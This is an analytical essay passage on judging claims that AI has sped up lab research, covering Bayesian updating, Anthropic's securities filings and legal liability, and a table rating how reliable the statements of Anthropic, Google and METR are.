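Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's research has doubled in speed, and the lab then announces that it has. If the lab is selling shares and would announce this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise only to 39%. If the announcement would instead force the lab to pay for expensive safeguards, and the lab would make it 50% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to 81%.

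Anthropic's November filings are difficult to judge because crossing the threshold brings obligations, which is a reason to avoid reporting it, but also advertises the models, which is a reason to report it. The filings probably deserve more weight than a blog post and less than an admission that could only hurt the company.

Companies face more legal risk for false claims in a registration statement than on an earnings call. Anthropic said in June that it would offer shares only under the registration requirements of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 of that law lets investors sue over material misstatements or omissions in a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. To sue over a statement on an earnings call, investors generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was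 true, and a 1995 law protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings.

| Claim | Likely bias | Legal pressure to be accurate | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past revenue and computing commitments in Anthropic's prospectus | Upwards | Strong | Reliable about money, but not evidence of AI-driven research |
| Anthropic's November statements on its threshold | Unclear | Strong | Good evidence that the company took a doubling seriously, weaker evidence of the exact pace |
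| "Less than a factor of 2" in the August risk report | Downwards | Weaker | The true figure could easily have been just below 2 or above it |
| Staff reports of a 12-fold productivity gain | Upwards | Very weak | Evidence that AI helps, not of how much |
| Pichai's forecast to investors | Upwards | Moderate for facts, weak for forecasts | Modest evidence until Google publishes measurements |
| METR's estimate of 1.9 | No obvious direction, though METR needs access to labs | Mostly its reputation | The best single estimate, with less certainty about the causes that Anthropic redacted |

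As a listed company, Anthropic will have to publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders will be able to follow the revenue loop much more closely. The accounts won't have to show how fast its models improve or how much of its research Claude does. For that, outsiders will still depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish and what its evaluators are allowed to report.
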